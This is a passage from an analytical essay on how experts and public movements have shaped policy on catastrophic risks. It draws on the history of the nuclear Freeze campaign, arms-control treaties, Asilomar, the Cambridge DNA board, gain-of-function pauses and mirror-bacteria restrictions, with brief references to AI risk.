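The most direct way for experts to regain credibility is to provide evidence that outsiders can verify, especially if the experts commit in advance to publishing the results whatever they are. Experts could also address a small group of decision-makers, or countries could form coalitions, so that fewer separate parties have to be convinced. More surprisingly, Colo and Pommey find that experts do better when they admit how uncertain they are, because this allows for a case in which they would want to reassure people. It also helps to explain how badly each listener could suffer, and to have experts who side with the people most exposed to the harm.

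For AI, tests that independent researchers can repeat are therefore better evidence than forecasts that the public has to take on trust. An incident that outsiders can investigate, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, is also better evidence than a forecast. Inspectors could supply verifiable evidence about biological weapons, which is another reason the lack of inspectors matters.

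Colo and Pommey don't claim that their model explains every failed warning. It assumes that experts agree, whereas AI researchers disagree publicly, and it leaves out the reputation an expert can build by being right. Polls also count against a literal reading of the model, in which a failed warning doesn't change beliefs at all. Since 2023, American liberals have become much more worried about extinction from AI, while conservatives' concern has barely changed. The model's mechanism should affect both groups equally, so this pattern better fits a rival explanation, that people accept warnings that suit their politics.

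The model also doesn't describe the roughly one in four Americans who think AI leaders' warnings are marketing, since they suspect the leaders of self-interest, not excessive concern for humanity. Still, research that Colo and Pommey cite suggests that listeners care a lot about whose interests a speaker serves, and an executive who profits from AI is harder to trust in that respect than Colo's selfless expert.

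### Those who contribute anyway

If everyone were as selfish as these models assume, private donors would give almost nothing to prevent extinction. Even a billionaire who valued his own life at $10 billion would get only $10,000 worth of safety by funding the entire $1 billion programme. Donors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn must have other motives, whether concern for other people, an interest in the problem or a wish for recognition.

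Some donors do the opposite of free-riding. Effective altruists favour neglected causes, so they treat other people's failure to contribute as a reason to give.

Researchers have found generosity in laboratory experiments too. *Who Saves us From Risk?* (2024) describes a game in which players put between 1 and 20 units of their own money into a shared pool, which one participant then gambled in a card game. In earlier experiments, people had cooperated less when a shared resource was at risk, but altruists helped to keep cooperation going in this one. Every player had to put in at least one unit, whereas most people can refuse to contribute anything to reducing existential risk.

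Governments don't always behave as Olson's theory predicts either. He expected the members with the most at stake to carry a disproportionate share of the cost, and found this in military alliances, calling it the "exploitation of the great by the small". In AI testing, however, the smaller country seems to be doing more. The UK AI Security Institute has several times as many safety staff as its American counterpart, although the United States has about five times as many people. Britain may be acting partly for the good of the world, but it also gets benefits that free riders don't, such as early access to new models and a say in how other countries regulate them.

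The neglect of the Biological Weapons Convention is even harder to explain by free-riding. Ord has recommended raising its budget to $80 million a year. If each life is valued at $10 million, the United States alone would benefit enough to justify paying the full amount if it cut the annual risk of everyone dying by one in 42 million. A single large country could easily afford this, yet the treaty's support unit has four staff. Money can't be the main obstacle, because inspectors also need permission to enter other countries' laboratories, and a state that is willing to pay can't make up for one that refuses permission.

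## Did mass protest change nuclear policy?

Mancur Olson's theory predicts that very large groups will seldom organise for a benefit everyone would share. The American campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals in the early 1980s is the biggest exception for any of the three hazards, and historians still disagree about whether it changed anything. Specialists had been trying to restrain the weapons since 1945, usually without mass public support, so this section first covers what they achieved on their own.

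### The atomic scientists

In October 1945 the Truman administration backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a commission of soldiers and civilians. Breaking its secrecy rules could have meant up to ten years in prison (Garisto 2021, *December 1945*). Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that among the scientists who had built the bomb, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and (with some misgivings) Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, but many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not. The objectors disliked military control and wanted to exchange findings freely again now that the war was over, according to a history from Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge.

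That November they founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that they wrote to Congress and talked to the press, and that some discussed breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Facing many protests, a House committee started rewriting the bill, and Truman withdrew his support for it. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute that gave control to civilians, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

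According to *Nuclear Protest Movements*, the federation never had more than about 3,000 members, so this was a quick win for a small group. Some legislators had also opposed the first bill, but The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* confirms that it was the scientists who pressed the case against military control.

The founders of the Federation of American Scientists did not achieve their main goal, which, according to the federation's *Our History*, was international control of atomic energy. In June 1946 the United States offered to put its bomb production under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and both countries built arsenals. Civilian control of American weapons eventually meant that the president alone could order a launch.

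### How arms control reached Moscow

The political scientist Emanuel Adler argues that a later group of specialists had more success with the Soviet Union. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), he calls them an *epistemic community*, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy they want governments to adopt. These economists, physicists and strategists developed the modern theory of arms control, mostly between 1958 and 1960.

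Their theory started from the fear of a surprise attack. A country that expects to lose its missiles in such an attack has a reason to fire them first. If both sides' missiles can survive, neither gains by starting a war, because the other can still destroy its cities. Missile defense upsets this balance, because the side without it will worry that it can no longer retaliate and will build more missiles to get through. Both countries would therefore be safer if neither defended its cities, an idea that most senior American officers found very odd.

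The Pugwash conferences of scientists helped to spread the theory abroad. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. A smaller Soviet-American group met for ten years from 1965. Soviet leaders resisted the idea at first. By the account of Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, when he argued against missile defences to Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin angrily replied that defence was moral. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences.

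Adler explains where the treaty's reasoning came from better than he explains why the Soviet Union signed. He himself lists other Soviet motives, including America's lead in technology, a wish to be treated as an equal and the hope of saving money. Soviet leaders may also have learned more from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than from any conference paper.

The specialists also had some help from the public. In the late 1960s, people who lived near planned sites for Sentinel, an American missile defence system, objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs. In 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with a system meant mainly to protect missile silos. Probably few of the residents cared about the theory of stable deterrence, but their objections weakened a programme that the specialists who developed the theory wanted to stop.

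### From a four-page proposal to Central Park

The idea behind the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign also came from a specialist, Randall Forsberg, who had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm before founding her own in Massachusetts. In April 1980 she wrote a four-page proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Maar points out in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that others had suggested freezes before. A Quaker organisation had called for a one-sided freeze, and in 1979 Senator Mark Hatfield had proposed a mutual one that covered only deployment. Opponents could not easily call Forsberg's version surrender because it was mutual, and voters could understand it without learning jargon.

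Randy Kehler, a peace activist, put the idea on the ballot in three state senate districts in Massachusetts. In November 1980, 59% of voters there approved it (Cortright 2022, *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*). It passed in 30 of the 33 communities that voted for Ronald Reagan the same day.

Reagan's policies and his administration's statements then brought in much of the campaign's support. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson 2011) records that his first budget plan would have raised military spending from $162 billion to $343 billion in five years while cutting 83 social programmes. Members of his administration also talked openly about fighting a limited nuclear war. In a September 1981 Gallup poll, 70% of Americans said nuclear war was a real possibility. By the end of that year the campaign had tens of thousands of activists in 43 states. Support from churches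 made the campaign respectable. Evangelical Christians favoured a freeze by about three to one, although the conservative preacher Jerry Falwell campaigned against it, and in 1983 the Catholic bishops called for a mutual halt in the same words Forsberg had used.

On 12 June 1982 between 750,000 and a million people marched to a rally in New York's Central Park, then the largest political demonstration in American history. In November nine states voted on the nuclear freeze, and only Arizona rejected it. (Cortright counts ten states and the District of Columbia, probably because he includes Wisconsin, which voted in September.) California approved it by 52% to 48%. Maar reports that over a third of the national electorate voted on the question.

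This support was broad but fairly shallow. In a *Newsweek* poll in March 1982, 60% of Americans favoured a freeze while 43% had never heard of the campaign, so at least a few people must have supported an idea that was new to them. Congress was no more committed. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution on 5 May 1983, but it was non-binding and left the two governments to decide "when and how" to stop. Representatives risked very little by voting for it, much as people risk nothing by telling a pollster that they fear extinction. A week later Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, and in the autumn the Senate rejected the resolution. Forsberg's campaign had planned to spend several years building local support before going to Congress, but sympathetic politicians introduced the resolution sooner.

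### The White House campaign against the Freeze

Peterson points out that Reagan's diary entry for the day of the rally mentions a film he watched at Camp David but not the crowd in New York. His staff, however, took the movement seriously. In an April 1982 memo, the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security challenge and opportunity. Another official, Red Cavaney, warned that it would be "exceedingly difficult" to neutralise the movement completely and advised against mocking people whose beliefs might have moral roots.

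In May the White House set up a Public Affairs Group on Nuclear Issues under David Gergen, the communications director, and Robert McFarlane, Clark's deputy. McFarlane later told the historian Lawrence Wittner, who quotes him in Boston Review, that he brought in officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies and required each to make at least four public appearances in thirty days. In every city they had to visit a college, a civic group, a drive-time radio programme and another talk show. The effort lasted about a year.

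Other tactics were rougher. A White House memo in December 1982 suggested using the issue of abortion to divide the Catholic bishops. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped organise the big demonstrations, but an FBI report made public in March 1983 found that Moscow did not directly control or manipulate the movement.

That same month Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a missile shield. The physicist Edward Teller had written to him the previous July that such technology would be a good reply to supporters of a freeze. Maar and Peterson disagree about much else, but both think SDI took away the campaign's momentum, because Reagan could now say that he too had a plan to end the nuclear threat. SDI was also the kind of defence that arms control theorists had spent the 1960s arguing against. In 1984 Reagan beat Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze,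 in 49 of the 50 states.

### The case that protest worked

In December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles, most of them aimed at or based in Europe. START I, which reduced long-range weapons, followed in 1991. Neither treaty was a freeze, so if the Freeze campaign helped bring them about, it must have done so indirectly.

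*Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U.S. nuclear arms control policy*, a Stanford study, compares the Freeze with earlier protests against nuclear testing. It finds that activists can influence policy through elections, through splits among political elites that change votes in Congress, through officials who borrow activists' ideas, and through foreign governments that respond to public opinion.

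The evidence that protest affected policy is strongest for Congress. Reagan wanted 200 MX missiles and got 50. McFarlane told Wittner that the administration needed a credible arms control policy to get money for its weapons, and George Shultz, the secretary of state, warned Reagan after the 1984 election that Congress would not fund key weapons without meaningful negotiations. The Freeze doesn't deserve all the credit, because a separate campaign was lobbying against the MX at the same time.

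Elections had some influence too, though it is harder to see in the result. Reagan's campaign strategist, Richard Wirthlin, recalled considering fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability" in 1984. Reagan's language had already changed by then. On 17 April 1982, the day before a national week of teach-ins about nuclear war, he said in a radio address that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In July the conservative activist Terry Dolan complained that the peace movement had co-opted the administration, when the administration was supposed to co-opt the movement.

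In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel the deployment of new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea came from protesters' banners. But several officials have said that the offer was meant to be refused. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* quotes Thomas Graham of the US arms control agency calling it "a formula for stalemate", which would calm European opinion and let the deployment go ahead.

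Gorbachev accepted the offer in February 1987, when he dropped his demand that any deal on the European missiles also limit SDI. Notes from the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top committee, record him describing the move as a response to public opinion around the world. Shultz thought that backing out of the American offer then would have been "political dynamite". Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, admitted that she had gone along with the zero option hoping the Soviets would never accept it. If Wittner's reading is right, protest led the administration to make an insincere offer that it later had to honour.

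### Rival explanations

George H. W. Bush gave the opposite account in 1992, saying the administration had ignored the "nuclear freeze crowd" and that strength had brought peace. Wittner attributes the same view to the historian John Lewis Gaddis, though Gaddis also wrote that most observers thought Reagan's first proposals were meant to stall negotiations. Other writers credit Gorbachev, or Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons, which went back at least to 1945, when he belonged to a group that wanted to abolish them.

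The order of events is a reasonable test, and none of the four explanations passes it cleanly.

| Explanation | What it explains well | What it explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | Reagan's softer language from spring 1982, the zero option, the cut in MX missiles | The missiles reached Europe in 1983 despite huge protests, and the treaty came only in 1987 |
| The arms build-up | The Soviet Union accepted the zero option only after the American missiles had arrived | Soviet negotiators first reacted to the missiles by walking out, and Gorbachev later denied that American strength had overawed him |
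| Gorbachev | Years of deadlock ended within three years of his taking power | Reagan made a conciliatory speech in January 1984, fourteen months before Gorbachev became leader |
| Reagan's own beliefs | He welcomed Gorbachev's 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons, to his advisers' dismay | He held the same beliefs during the build-up of 1981 |

The speech of January 1984 has several possible causes. Shultz said that he and Reagan felt they could not leave matters as they stood after the European protests. But Reagan had also just watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and noted in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Some historians think he was also frightened to learn that a NATO exercise in November 1983 had alarmed Soviet intelligence. He was also facing an election.

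Another test is whether governments under more pressure from protest behaved differently. The Dutch government put off its decision on the missiles until 1985 because it doubted that parliament would approve them, and none ever arrived. West Germany had enormous demonstrations but took its missiles on time. So protest seems to have had a limited effect, delaying deployment where a government's majority was weak.

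Records of decisions would be better evidence than either test. The ideal document would show that protest led officials to reject a policy they preferred, or that they had chosen their eventual policy before protest began. Maar found many memos, but most of those he quotes are about how to win the public argument. They prove that the White House feared the Freeze but don't prove that it changed its negotiating position. Wittner's interviews are more direct. Officials who say that protesters influenced them have no obvious reason to flatter the protesters, but they were speaking years later, and his essay omits the citations readers would need to check the interviews. The Soviet Politburo notes are valuable because they were written at the time, though a leader who wanted a treaty for economic reasons might have mentioned world opinion only to win over his colleagues.

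Peterson argues that the White House treated the Freeze as an electoral problem rather than a foreign policy one, and that the movement failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term. He supports the first claim well, although a president who changes his foreign policy to win votes has still changed it. He asserts the second in a single sentence, and nearly all of his evidence comes from 1982 and early 1983. Shultz's warning about Congress, which came after the 1984 election, counts against the second claim.

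Protest probably made the administration negotiate sooner and more seriously than it had intended, and helped to limit the MX. It would probably not have produced the INF Treaty without a Soviet leader who was willing to give up more missiles than the Americans did. Wittner makes a much stronger claim, that a worldwide citizens' campaign was the main cause of modern nuclear arms control. The ABM Treaty does not fit this claim well, because specialists supplied the ideas and governments had many reasons of their own. Cortright also credits the movement, but he led SANE, one of its main organisations, during the protests.

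### After the Cold War

The Freeze campaign merged with SANE in 1987. In 1991 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock at seventeen minutes to midnight, the furthest it has ever been. The Soviet Union had collapsed and the number of warheads was falling quickly, so most people had good reason to turn to other things, though thousands of warheads remain ready for use today.

This looks a lot like the last stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which institutions outlast public interest. Diplomats kept negotiating treaties, inspectors kept visiting bases, and foundations paid outside experts, as MacArthur did until it left the field. Cortright writes that nuclear issues have had low salience in recent decades.

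Fear of nuclear war has outlasted the protest movement. In YouGov's autumn 2025 poll, nearly half of Americans expected their country to get into a nuclear war within ten years. Gallup asked a different question in 1981, when 30% thought the chance of nuclear war was good or certain, so we can't say in which year Americans were more afraid. Fear on roughly this scale helped fill Central Park with protesters in 1982, but it has not done so since. The earlier movement also had a simple demand, thousands of local groups and the support of the churches, and the president's words seemed to be making war more likely.

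Without a mass protest movement, nuclear treaties have few defenders other than specialists. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and from the INF Treaty in 2019. Specialists objected both times, but no large public campaign forced either president to reconsider.

### A ban without the nuclear states

Campaigners did win a treaty of their own in this period. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that began in Australia in 2007, worked with governments such as Austria's and Mexico's to promote a complete ban. They focused on what the weapons do to people rather than on deterrence, and took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons won the votes of 122 states in July 2017 and came into force in January 2021. It bans members from making, possessing, hosting or threatening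 to use the weapons.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in negotiating the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none has joined it since. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they never intended to join. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend, largely because its parliament had insisted, and it cast the only vote against. Most of the states that joined had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the ban has not removed any warheads.

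ICAN hopes that the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful, as happened with landmines. The United States never joined the 1997 landmine treaty but largely stopped using the mines anyway. The precedent is fair, but it became less encouraging in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. States that feel threatened may be just as reluctant to give up nuclear weapons.

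The Freeze never got the agreement it asked for, but its supporters could vote against an American president, and those in Congress could refuse him money for missiles. ICAN got almost exactly the treaty text it wanted, mostly with the votes of governments that had no nuclear weapons to give up. It also resembled the atomic scientists of 1945 more than the crowd in Central Park, because a fairly small number of professional campaigners and diplomats won the treaty while most citizens of the nuclear-armed states hardly noticed.

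### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026 left the two largest nuclear arsenals without any binding limit for the first time in decades.

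No protests like those of 1982 followed the expiry of New START, perhaps partly because an expiry is hard to protest against. In 1979 President Carter planned to base the MX missile in Utah and Nevada, and NATO agreed to put other new missiles in Western Europe, so people in those places could picture one near their homes. Neither the United States nor Russia had to build or move anything on the day New START expired. Any consequences will be extra warheads on existing missiles, which nobody outside a military base would see.

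In an AP-NORC poll that month, most Americans said they had little or no trust in Trump's decisions about nuclear weapons. But even after the treaty ended, nuclear policy did not have its own category in Gallup's monthly question about the country's most important problem.

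## What happened when specialists governed risky biology?

In the 1970s, biologists who grew worried about their own experiments stopped them for about seven months and wrote rules for resuming them. American laboratories still follow later versions of those rules. The biologists could stop the work themselves, whereas the atomic scientists of 1945 had to persuade a government that already had the bomb. Biology is therefore the best test, among the three hazards, of how well specialists govern themselves.

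### Asilomar

In June 1973, at a conference in New Hampshire, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described a way to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some of his listeners feared it could create dangerous new microbes, such as a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus. On the last morning, the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards.

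The academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed an experiment of this kind after colleagues objected. Berg chose a small committee. In July 1974 it asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until they understood the risks better. It also called for an international meeting, which was held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

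*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes that meeting in detail. Fredrickson is a sympathetic witness, since a few months after the meeting he became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Berg took suggestions on whom to invite but made the final choice himself. He invited about 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries, nearly all of them leading molecular biologists. The 16 journalists had to agree to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

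Berg's committee limited the agenda to safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own and that the public should take part. The organisers handed out copies, but the conference never formally discussed it. At the close, a Soviet delegate said that the scientific community could stay united in a politically divided world, though his government was by then secretly setting up a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

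A few lawyers spoke on the third evening. They told the scientists that the public was paying for the research and would insist on a say in it. One suggested that even the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the rules. According to Fredrickson, this mostly made the scientists more determined to settle the matter among themselves.

The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement. It sorted experiments by risk and matched each level to safety precautions, including the use of weakened microbes that could not survive outside a laboratory. It also deferred some experiments. When Berg called the final vote, only four or five people opposed the statement. One of them, Stanley Cohen, protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. James Watson also voted against it. He had signed the 1974 appeal, but had since decided that the moratorium should end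 without such detailed restrictions.

According to Fredrickson, an NIH committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and full guidelines followed in June 1976. That was fast, and the grading was precise enough for most of the research to resume. NIH began substantially relaxing the rules at the end of 1978, as evidence grew that the standard laboratory bacterium was unlikely to become dangerous.

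Critics have objected less to the rules than to who made them. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes a view of the meeting as an elitist exercise that set aside social and ethical questions to keep scientists in control of science. The organisers' willingness to halt their own work counts against the most cynical version of this criticism, but the guests did have interests to protect. Cobb (2025) points out in *Money and murder* that some of them worked for companies. Stanford had also applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's technique three months before the meeting.

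### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 Harvard University planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research. Some of its own biologists objected, a local weekly published an exposé, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two public hearings. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who according to Cambridge Day loathed Harvard, warned that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. More usefully, at the first hearing, recorded in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room, himself included, didn't understand their abbreviations.

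According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the experiments NIH considered more dangerous, and later extended it. The council also asked for a board to examine the research. Many people wanted it to include a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. In a letter to the council, the Cambridge City Manager (1976) rejected this because he thought it would set the members against each other. He appointed eight residents with no stake in the research, including a nurse, a physician, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, who served as chairman.

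After hearing from scientists on both sides, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with further local safeguards. Mayor Vellucci asked for another 90 days of moratorium and got 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, a report in Harvard's student newspaper. In February the council made the board's proposals law. Vellucci's amendment to ban the research failed. He then voted for the ordinance, making the decision unanimous, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

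A group of laypeople reached much the same technical conclusion as leading molecular biologists. They took longer, and the city delayed some experiments for about seven months. But even the research's loudest opponent accepted the result, and Cambridge got legally binding rules that covered every laboratory in the city, whereas NIH could bind only the institutions it funded.

This was one city, and few cities have so many biologists available to explain their work. The board could also start from guidelines that specialists had already written, so the case is better evidence that citizens can judge a technical proposal than that they can write one.

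### Bird flu and the funding pause

The next major dispute was about *gain-of-function research*, which here means experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous. In 2011 two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so in nature. Critics thought the researchers were creating the same danger that the experiments were meant to predict.

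A US government advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind in March 2012 after the researchers revised their papers. Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers, including the heads of both laboratories, announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they kept up for a year. Berg's committee had begun a similar pause in 1974 because it didn't know how dangerous the work was, whereas the flu researchers were confident in their safety measures and wanted time to explain the benefits. They also decided for themselves when to start again.

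Few people outside biology had pressed for the pause. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson recalls that journalists reported the experiments first and that a tiny number of scientists then took up the cause, despite steady resistance from other researchers. He is a virologist who campaigns against such experiments, but this part of his account fits the record.

Accidents affected policy more than arguments did. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. In July, a group of scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for a halt to experiments that could create pandemic pathogens until someone had properly compared the risks and benefits. Other scientists organised in response and said the existing rules were good enough. In October, the White House paused federal funding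 for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them proceed.

Three years of deliberation followed. The government paid a consultancy for a risk assessment of more than a thousand pages, and the government's advisers discussed it at meetings where members of the public could comment. But no board of ordinary people heard the evidence and made a recommendation, as one had in Cambridge.

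In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and a committee in the health department began reviewing the riskiest proposals before they received funding. The department kept the committee's membership and discussions secret. The agencies that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it to the committee, and they referred only three in the first few years. In 2019 a reporter for *Science* revealed that the department had approved new work at both laboratories that began the dispute, but outsiders had no way to judge whether the approvals were sensible.

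### The 2025 order

Because of Covid-19, specialists lost control of decisions about risky biology. Nobody has established where the virus came from, but in an early 2023 YouGov poll about two-thirds of Americans said it had probably or definitely come from a Chinese laboratory. On 5 May 2025, one day before stricter rules from the Biden administration were due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), he accuses the Biden administration of lax oversight. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* links the order to the president's views on Covid's origin.

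NIH responded within two days by announcing that it would take no more applications for such research and intended to suspend current funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Trump had given his officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, but the White House did not approve it until 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

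The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". A single national review body must examine borderline projects before they can be funded. Scientists first assess their own proposals and sign a statement of the result. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists declared not dangerous. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

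This policy addresses some weaknesses of the 2017 system. The review body must publish an annual report, and the agency that wants to fund a borderline project no longer decides alone whether it needs review. But the policy still doesn't prohibit privately funded research, which would take a new law, and the person who wants to do the experiment still makes the first judgement. Universities must set up review panels of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences, but they are only "encouraged" to include somebody from the local community, whereas Cambridge gave laypeople a much larger role in 1976.

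The new system is not fully in place. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives mid-November 2026 as the implementation date. But the policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write their guidance. The 2025 suspension stays in force until they have done so and the review body exists. In a newsletter of 17 November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still said a working group would explore the options for private research.

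Scientists disagree about the policy. ASM, the main American society of microbiologists, objected in a public statement that the policy defines several categories of research broadly, and that shutting them down will impede the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the policy is a step towards raising standards abroad, but that the United States should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research. Even some supporters of tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends objective criteria for deciding what counts as dangerous. Wain-Hobson, who thinks the policy is excellent, challenges its opponents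 to name one vaccine, drug or test that came from dangerous gain-of-function work rather than ordinary genetics.

His challenge is good, but it doesn't address the complaint about wording. A researcher who could lose funding for five years for misjudging a phrase like "significant negative societal consequences" may avoid useful work that nobody meant to ban. Specialists at their best, as at Asilomar, are good at specifying which research to restrict.

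NIH has consulted more widely on a related change. In August 2026 it published a draft biosafety policy that would replace the guidelines descended from Asilomar and cover all biological hazards. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes six regional listening sessions held before the draft. Written comments are open until 19 October. The scientists of 1975 held no such sessions, though NIH will still make the decision itself.

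### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about "mirror" bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves, and living things consistently use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and microbes that normally control bacteria might be unable to attack it. In the worst case, it could spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants.

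The authors thought that making such a bacterium was at least ten years away. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless new evidence showed it would be safe. Some had been working towards mirror cells themselves. One, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up that line of research.

Other scientists took up the warning at a series of meetings, including one at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Then, in the July 2026 policy, the US government listed the "creation of mirror organisms" among the things it will not fund. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes this as what many of the *Science* authors wanted. The provision is a six-word footnote and applies only to research with US federal funding.

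The footnote came about 19 months after the warning, almost exactly the same interval as between the 1973 letter about recombinant DNA and the first NIH rules. But mirror bacteria were an easier case. No laboratory had any and no company was selling them, so researchers lost very little by giving them up. The flu researchers of 2012 would have had to give up their main line of work.

Decisions about the earlier steps towards making a mirror bacterium may be harder. Mirror-image molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but developing some of the tools for making them would also be a step towards a mirror bacterium. Scientists disagree about which steps to restrict. The public has had almost no part in the discussion, and most people have probably never heard of mirror bacteria.

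### How well did the specialists govern themselves?

The main decisions compare as follows.

| Decision | Who pressed for it | Whom it bound | The public's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | Molecular biologists | Nobody, legally | None |
| Asilomar rules, 1975 | The same biologists | Laboratories with federal money | Journalists watched |
| Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | Dissenting scientists, the mayor and residents | Every laboratory in the city | Hearings and a citizens' board |
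| Bird flu pause, 2012 | Flu researchers, under criticism | Nobody, legally | None |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Critical scientists and the White House | Federally funded projects on three viruses | Could attend meetings on what to do next |
| Review rules, 2017 | Federal officials and their scientific advisers | Projects funded by the health department | Could comment on the plans, but not see the reviews |
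| Order and policy, 2025–2026 | The Trump administration and some campaigners | Institutions with federal money for biology | Indirect, through elections |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024–2026 | Biologists, some of whom had hoped to make them | Research with US federal money | Almost none |

The specialists saw the danger first in every case except perhaps the flu experiments, where journalists raised the alarm. They could also stop quickly, because a few hundred people who know each other can agree to a moratorium without legislation. No parliament would have thought of using weakened microbes to make laboratory work safer, or worried about mirror molecules in 2024.

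The specialists' weakness was their lack of independence. Biologists readily restrained themselves when the halt was short or the research was still hypothetical. When a halt threatened established laboratories, they disagreed, and the researchers who stood to lose most argued that the work was safe. They may have been right, but a scientist whose career depends on an experiment is a poor judge of whether anyone should do it. For most of this history, such scientists helped write the rules, interpret them or decide when a pause should end.

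Voluntary pauses also bind only those who agree with them. The biologists at Asilomar could not stop a weapons programme, and an American funding rule doesn't apply to a privately funded laboratory or to one abroad that takes no American money. Only governments can restrict the work that these measures don't cover.

More public involvement does not always help. Voters influenced both the Cambridge ordinance and the 2025 order. In Cambridge, a few citizens spent months learning about the subject and then set conditions. In 2025, a president acted on widespread suspicion about one pandemic, without hearings, and left scientists to work out afterwards what he had banned. The Cambridge method produced clearer rules and less resentment, though nobody has tried it nationally for this research.

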